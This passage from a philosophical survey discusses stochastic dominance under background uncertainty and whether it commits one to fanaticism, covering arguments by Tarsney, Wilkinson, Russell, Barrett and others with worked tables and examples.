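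The theory handles infinite prizes as well as it handles the St. Petersburg game. A 10 per cent chance of heaven dominates a 1 per cent chance if the options are otherwise alike. But if taking a chance of heaven means a sure loss, the theory permits either taking it or declining.

One can also accept the results about background uncertainty without accepting the theory. Expected utility theory and its main rivals already forbid dominated options, so their followers, if they accept the premises about the background, must also come close to maximizing expected value when the background is wide enough.

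Tarsney argues that denying **large tails** means becoming ever more confident in fine distinctions for which we have no evidence. Somewhere in the trillions, one total would have to be vastly more probable than the total one life lower. He also appeals to cosmology, which has found no upper limit on the size of the universe. On one prior proposed by Vardanyan and colleagues in 2009, the probability density of a volume V falls only as V^(−5/3), far more slowly than an exponential. If average welfare might be either positive or negative, total welfare then has large tails in both directions. Wilkinson goes further in *The unexpected value of the future*, arguing that our evidence supports a distribution like the Cauchy, which has no expected value.

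Tarsney's simplest argument is that the heaviest-tailed distribution in a mixture determines the mixture's tails. If someone is 99 per cent sure of a normal distribution and gives 1 per cent credence to a Laplace one, their overall distribution has large tails, because the Laplace part supplies nearly all the probability far enough out. A sceptic therefore has to be certain that the tails are thin. The argument is hard to reject, but it makes a requirement of rationality depend on the probabilities of totals that nobody expects to see.

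**Independence.** Suppose the Basic Gamble caused a death exactly when the rest of the world was going worse than the median, and saved two lives otherwise. Its expected value would be unchanged, but it would lower the chance of reaching any given low total. Real choices can have a milder version of this problem. For example, whether shrimp can suffer affects both the value of reforming shrimp farms and the amount of suffering already in the oceans.

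A partial remedy is to compare the options separately under each answer to the shared question. An option that dominates under every answer also dominates overall. But reforming shrimp farms fails this test, because if shrimp cannot suffer, reform does no good and saving a person is better. Dominance is less likely to settle choices that depend on such questions.

The argument requires **additivity**, meaning that an outcome's total value is the value of the choice plus the value of the background. Total utilitarians already accept this, because they rank worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare. Other views mainly need to hold that a background shared by two outcomes doesn't affect which is better. Someone who cares about average welfare rejects this, because adding a moderately happy person raises the average in a miserable world and lowers it in a very happy one. Duties and promises are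 less of an obstacle, because Tarsney treats them as further contributions to an option's value, and only extreme views would give them as much weight as a billion lives.

If the world already contains infinite value, saving two more lives may not increase the total. Tarsney replies that dominance can still rank options that carry the same chances of infinite outcomes. Suppose two options each have a 45 per cent chance of an infinitely good world and a 45 per cent chance of an infinitely bad one. In the remaining cases, the first yields a total of 10 and the second 11. The expected values are undefined, but the second option dominates. The reply works only for someone who gives the universe some chance of being finite, or who has another way to compare infinite worlds. Tarsney admits that philosophers have not agreed on how to compare them.

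### Methuselah's Box

It may still seem absurd that the welfare of beings in galaxies we can never reach should decide whether a local risk is worth taking. Separability is the principle that it should not. Tarsney answers with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 years of happy life for sure, or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 years and otherwise nothing. The gamble gives him more years on average (150), but either choice seems reasonable.

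The case changes if a box will later generate a random number from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with half its probability within 10,000 of zero. Methuselah will receive that many extra years, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative, and happy and unhappy years cancel out. Neither option now guarantees him 100 happy years, so he can no longer choose the safe one for that reason. The gamble gives him a 50.2 per cent chance of at least 100 happy years, against 50 per cent for the safe option, and a better chance of reaching every other total too. For a utilitarian, welfare in distant galaxies plays the same role as the years from the box, because it does not matter whose welfare it is.

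The story is convincing about Methuselah because he will experience the total himself. A critic can reply that a benefactor should care about the difference she makes, which doesn't include the galaxies. On this view the background doesn't matter, and the safe option remains permissible. But she may then knowingly choose an option that gives the world as a whole a lower chance of reaching any given level of value. That is hard to defend if her aim is a better world, though not everyone who helps others has that aim.

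### Does the theory leave too much open?

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" that the theory gives no ranking when neither option dominates, and would use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. The complaint is fair when there is no background uncertainty, because the theory would then permit choosing a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001 people over saving 1,000 for sure, or a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 people over a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000.

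The Laplace background used above already rules out both choices. Its density changes by a factor of only about 400 over 1,000 lives, while the areas in favour of the better option are 99,000 and 4,950 times as large as those against it. The choices it leaves open are mostly between modest benefits and remote chances of enormous ones, where many people want to be free to choose either way.

Tarsney's theory can permit a series of choices that together lose money. Suppose that neither of two options dominates the other, even after a small fee is subtracted from either one. Someone may then pay the fee to swap the first for the second and pay again to swap back. Each swap is permissible on its own, but she ends up with her original option, minus two fees. Expected utility theory rules this out by requiring a single consistent ranking. A defender of Tarsney's theory could instead apply it to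 whole plans, since swapping twice is dominated by never swapping. Anyone following the theory would then have to take their earlier choices into account when making later ones.

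## Does dominance commit us to fanaticism?

Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good, any non-zero chance of another good is better if that other good is great enough. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) introduces the view with a donor who has $2,000 to give. She can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or she can fund research into computers made from positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but success would make infinitely many blissful lives possible. A fanatic thinks the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and would still think so if success made only a finite but large enough number of these lives possible.

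The question matters for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is among our most important moral priorities. If fanaticism is true, even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction can outrank preventing thousands of deaths for certain, as long as the future could be good enough. If it is false, longtermists must show that their projects' chances of success are not too small. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if every additional life counts equally, but many people reject the theory for that reason. First-order dominance is a better starting point for an argument for fanaticism, since almost every decision theory respects it.

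### A distant planet

Dominance alone does not rank a small chance of saving a huge number of lives above saving one life for sure. Arguments for that ranking usually add separability, the premise that whatever we cannot affect is irrelevant to our choice. Philosophers have long used a similar idea against average utilitarianism. Because average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average welfare, it implies that whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

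Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas based an argument for fanaticism on this idea, and *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) gives a simpler version that uses dominance. Suppose Safe saves one life for sure, while Risky saves four with probability 0.28 and otherwise none. Neither choice affects a distant planet, but the number of happy lives there is correlated with whether Risky succeeds.

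| Probability | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe + planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky + planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With either option, the total is at least 1 life. The chances of at least 2, 3 and 4 lives are 0.76, 0.52 and 0.28 with Risky, and 0.72, 0.48 and 0.24 with Safe. Risky therefore dominates Safe once we include the planet. Separability lets us remove the planet without changing the ranking, so Risky is better than Safe.

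With more states in the table, Risky's chance of success can be as small as we like. Suppose Risky succeeds with probability p, the remaining probability is divided equally among n other states, and the prize is n + 1 lives. The argument works whenever each of the other states is less likely than p. For a one-in-a-million chance, a million other states and a prize of 1,000,001 lives are enough. Each other state is less likely than p exactly when p × (n + 1) is greater than 1, which is when Risky has the higher expected value. The argument therefore supports much more than fanaticism, because it also counts against ordinary caution about moderate risks.

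### Research on the Indus Valley

Wilkinson has another argument, which replaces separability with two principles:

- **Background Independence:** adding the same certain outcome to two prospects never changes which is better.
- **Negative Reflection:** if A would not be better than B given any possible answer to some question, then A is not better than B.

Suppose someone denies that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, is ever better than saving one life for sure. She is also uncertain how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley, and her uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of a million lives. As the previous section explained, this background uncertainty makes the long shot dominate saving one life for sure if its prize is large enough, so she then has to prefer the long shot.

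With years of research, however, she could find out exactly how much value there was. The background would then be a known amount, and by Background Independence the long shot would no longer be better. She knows before she starts that this would be true whatever the research revealed. By Negative Reflection, the long shot is therefore not better now, which contradicts dominance. Wilkinson thinks accepting this inconsistency is more absurd than accepting fanaticism.

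The background has to be independent of the gamble. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* simplifies the argument with a correlated planet like the one in the table, but this does not work. Anyone who learned that the planet has no happy lives would know that Risky had succeeded, and then even an opponent of fanaticism would prefer Risky.

### Russell's two replies

In reply to the first argument, Russell argues that dominance contradicts separability, so no sound argument can use both. In one example, someone tosses a dime until it lands heads and tosses a penny once. Game W is the St. Petersburg game played with the dime. It produces w happy lives, where w is 2, 4, 8 and so on. Games X and Y also depend on the penny.

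| | Penny lands heads | Penny lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| W here and W on the planet | 2w | 2w |
| X here and Y on the planet | 2w | 2w |

X has a ½ chance of producing 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3 and a ⅛ chance of 7. Each prize is one life fewer than W's at the same probability. Y has the same odds and prizes as X, so W dominates both. By separability, replacing W with X here makes things worse, and replacing W with Y on the planet makes them worse again. But the last two rows of the table are identical, so the two changes together leave the total unchanged.

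This could not happen if W had a finite average, because X would then have the same average as W. The result goes back to the 2009 proof by Seidenfeld and colleagues, who concluded that prospects with the same odds need not be equally good. Russell finds that hard to accept, because it would then matter morally which sequence of coin tosses decided a game.

The planet argument needs separability only for prospects with finitely many outcomes, and this weaker principle is consistent with dominance. But Russell asks what could justify the restriction. The idea behind separability is that distant events we cannot affect are irrelevant, and that idea doesn't depend on how many outcomes those events might have.

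Russell's second reply is that dominance and Negative Reflection together refute fanaticism. If fanaticism is true, we can choose a series of prizes growing so fast that a 1-in-2ⁿ chance of the nth prize is always better than the previous prize plus one life for sure. A game that offers all these prizes at St. Petersburg odds is then better than any prize it could pay, even with a life added.

Two such games, Plain and Plus, are played with separate coins, and each prize in Plus is one life more than the matching prize in Plain. Plus dominates Plain. But whatever Plus pays, playing Plain is better than getting that amount for certain. Plus is therefore not better than Plain given any particular payout, so by Negative Reflection it is not better overall. This contradicts dominance, so anyone who accepts both dominance and Negative Reflection has to reject fanaticism, and Wilkinson's second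 argument cannot be sound.

Negative Reflection also conflicts with dominance if some outcomes are incomparable, as in the earlier example of the two holiday vouchers. Still, Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false, because every remaining consistent view has strange implications.

### Separability for independent prospects

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, accepts that unrestricted separability is false and limits the principle to backgrounds that are independent of the options. The restricted principle does not apply to Russell's games, because the same coins decide them all. It does not apply to the planet in the table either, but a fanatic can use an independent background with large tails instead. The long shot dominates with that background, and restricted separability then implies that the long shot is also better without it.

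Wilkinson's most promising justification for the restriction is that, given any particular value of an independent background, the chooser faces the same two options with the same amount added to every outcome. If she would make the same choice whatever that value is, she should make it without knowing the value. This rule is weaker than Negative Reflection and does not apply to Plain and Plus, because learning the outcome of Plus replaces a game with a fixed prize.

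*In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) objects that the restriction abandons the original idea. If the ancient Egyptians are irrelevant because we cannot affect them, they should be irrelevant even if their welfare is correlated with the results of our choices. Some correlation is also likely in practice, since both may depend on facts about physics or human nature.

Wilkinson's rule explains why the restricted principle covers independent backgrounds but not Russell's games, so the restriction is not arbitrary. But the restricted principle is far stronger than it looks. Pomatto and colleagues proved that if one option has a higher average than another, adding a suitable independent background to both makes the first stochastically dominate the second. Restricted separability then lets us remove that background. The principle therefore implies that an even chance of saving three lives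 is better than saving one for sure, and Wilkinson acknowledges that, with dominance, it yields almost all the rankings of expected value theory. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to save the one life for sure already has a reason to reject the principle, whatever they think about tiny probabilities.

### A ceiling on utility

We can avoid fanaticism while keeping dominance by putting a ceiling on utility. Suppose the utility of n lives is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which rises with every life but never reaches 1. Without the planet, Safe has a utility of 0.5 and Risky has an expected utility of about 0.26. With the planet, Safe has 0.755 and Risky has 0.773. Including the planet reverses the ranking, so this theory violates separability.

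The function satisfies Background Independence, because adding k lives for certain divides the gap between each outcome's utility and the ceiling by 2ᵏ. But it avoids fanaticism only if totals cannot be negative. A world in which suffering outweighs happiness by ten lives has a total of −10 and a utility of −1,023, and utility has no lower limit. A tiny risk of a large enough disaster is then worse than a serious loss for certain, which is fanaticism about bad outcomes. Russell proves a more general result by replacing Negative Reflection with a weaker principle that applies only when a question has finitely many answers. This principle, dominance, Background Independence and some assumptions about comparing and offsetting good and bad outcomes together imply fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both.

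A theory with both a ceiling and a floor on the utility of the total avoids both kinds, but it violates Background Independence. Another option is to give each region of the universe its own ceiling and floor and add up the regions' utilities. Russell points out that this satisfies dominance and even unrestricted separability. The total number of lives no longer determines how good an outcome is, so Risky no longer dominates in the table. But a distant galaxy could then become so full of value that no number of extra happy lives there would make up for a large loss here.

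Barrett argues that ceilings also give the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Suppose someone is almost certain that the world contains ten billion people, but gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ to being the only person in it. She must choose between an option that adds 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the world is large and an option that adds one happy life if she is alone. If ten billion lives are close enough to the ceiling, the ceiling implies that she should choose the second option, even though it offers only a tiny chance of a small gain and the first offers an almost certain and enormous one.

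### Ranking options by the difference one makes

Another response is to compare only the differences that one's options make. In the table, Safe makes a difference of one life whatever happens on the planet. Risky makes an average difference of 1.12 lives, but usually makes none. Someone who maximizes the expected difference therefore chooses Risky. Someone sufficiently cautious about the difference she makes chooses Safe, even though Safe is dominated once we include what happens on the planet.

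In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that such caution conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. They describe Jon, who could help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. It would be perverse for Jon to hope for a severe landslide just because he would save more people that way.

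Greaves and colleagues also find that caution about the difference one makes oneself can be collectively self-defeating. Suppose ten thousand people each face an independent choice between Safe and Risky. If they all choose Safe, they save 10,000 lives, but if they all choose Risky, they will almost certainly save more, and about 11,200 on average. Greaves and colleagues do not say that such caution is always wrong, because people may have legitimate aims besides benevolence.

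Barrett is willing to give up dominance for total outcomes, and finds most attractive a view that ignores tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. A more familiar view, tail discounting, ignores the very best and very worst total outcomes of each prospect, up to some small probability. Tail discounting keeps dominance, but its ranking can depend on things we cannot affect. Suppose a research project has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives, and a charity would save 1,000 people for sure. Tail discounting ranks the charity higher. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever we do, such a total is no longer improbable enough to ignore, and tail discounting ranks the research higher. Barrett's preferred view ranks the charity higher in both cases.

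Barrett defends giving up dominance by citing St. Petersburg games like Russell's, where two games with identical odds can lead to totals of which one dominates the other. If what we cannot affect is irrelevant, equally good differences should lead to equally good totals, so we must give up dominance over totals. But a cautious person who looks only at differences violates dominance even in the table, which contains no infinite prospects, so the problem is not confined to St. Petersburg games.

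Beckstead and Thomas give another argument against a threshold for ignoring probabilities. Suppose someone has one year to live, and a devil offers to replace it with ten years with probability 0.999, and otherwise immediate death. He then offers to replace that gamble with a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving. To avoid this, she must at some point refuse a much longer life because of a tiny fall in probability. Barrett replies that the boundary between negligible and other probabilities is vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains, so we should not expect to find one trade that is obviously the first mistake.

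### Against anti-fanaticism

We can reject fanaticism without accepting the opposite view, that small enough probabilities must never outweigh a certain gain. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that this view is untenable when applied to realistic choices. Someone who works to prevent human extinction usually adds slightly to a chance of survival that may already be substantial, rather than turning certain doom into a tiny chance of survival. An anti-fanatic who wants to resist longtermist arguments must therefore hold that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however far apart the two outcomes are.

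Suppose that one-third counts as a small enough probability. The three states are equally likely, and each number below represents an outcome one improvement better than the next lower number.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table improves the outcome in every state by one level and then lowers it by four levels in a single state. The anti-fanatic prefers B to A, C to B and D to C, because each time a sure improvement outweighs a loss with a probability of only one-third. But A turns out better than D in every state. If the threshold is one in a million, a million steps lead to the same result.

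The argument needs only three assumptions: there is no best possible outcome, getting a better outcome for sure is preferable to getting a worse one for sure, and preferences do not run in a circle. The second is much weaker than first-order dominance. Tarsney regards the third as the most controversial, but still thinks that giving it up is a serious drawback.

Barrett's preferred view allows such circles. Someone who follows it and measures differences from whatever she currently holds may pay a small fee for each trade from A to D, and then pay again to return to A. Barrett replies that fanatics face something worse. A fanatic who holds Plain will pay a little to swap it for Plus, and once she sees the outcome of Plus, she will give up any finite amount to have Plain back. This shows that fanatics have a similar problem, but it does not make the circle in the table more reasonable.

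Tail discounting and a ceiling on utility both avoid such circles, so neither can be anti-fanatical in every case. For example, if the risk of extinction is about one-half, tail discounting gives a tiny reduction in that risk as much weight as expected value theory does. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should favour a middle view, on which someone may have no preference between a long shot and a sure good. His theory that any undominated option is permissible is one such view.

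Tarsney's theory relies on the same mathematics as the fanatic's argument, but the two use background uncertainty differently. To show that a 10⁻³⁰ chance of some enormous good is better than saving one life for sure, a fanatic can imagine background uncertainty wide enough for the long shot to dominate. Separability then lets the fanatic drop the background and apply the ranking even to someone who has no such uncertainty. Tarsney rejects separability and uses the uncertainty we actually have, so dominance requires a long shot only if its probability is above the threshold set by that uncertainty.

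Wilkinson uses this result to argue that we would gain little by rejecting fanaticism, since dominance would still require many choices that seem fanatical. But unless the donor's uncertainty about the rest of the world spans about 10¹⁰⁰ lives, dominance permits her to buy the bednets instead of taking a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance on positronium.
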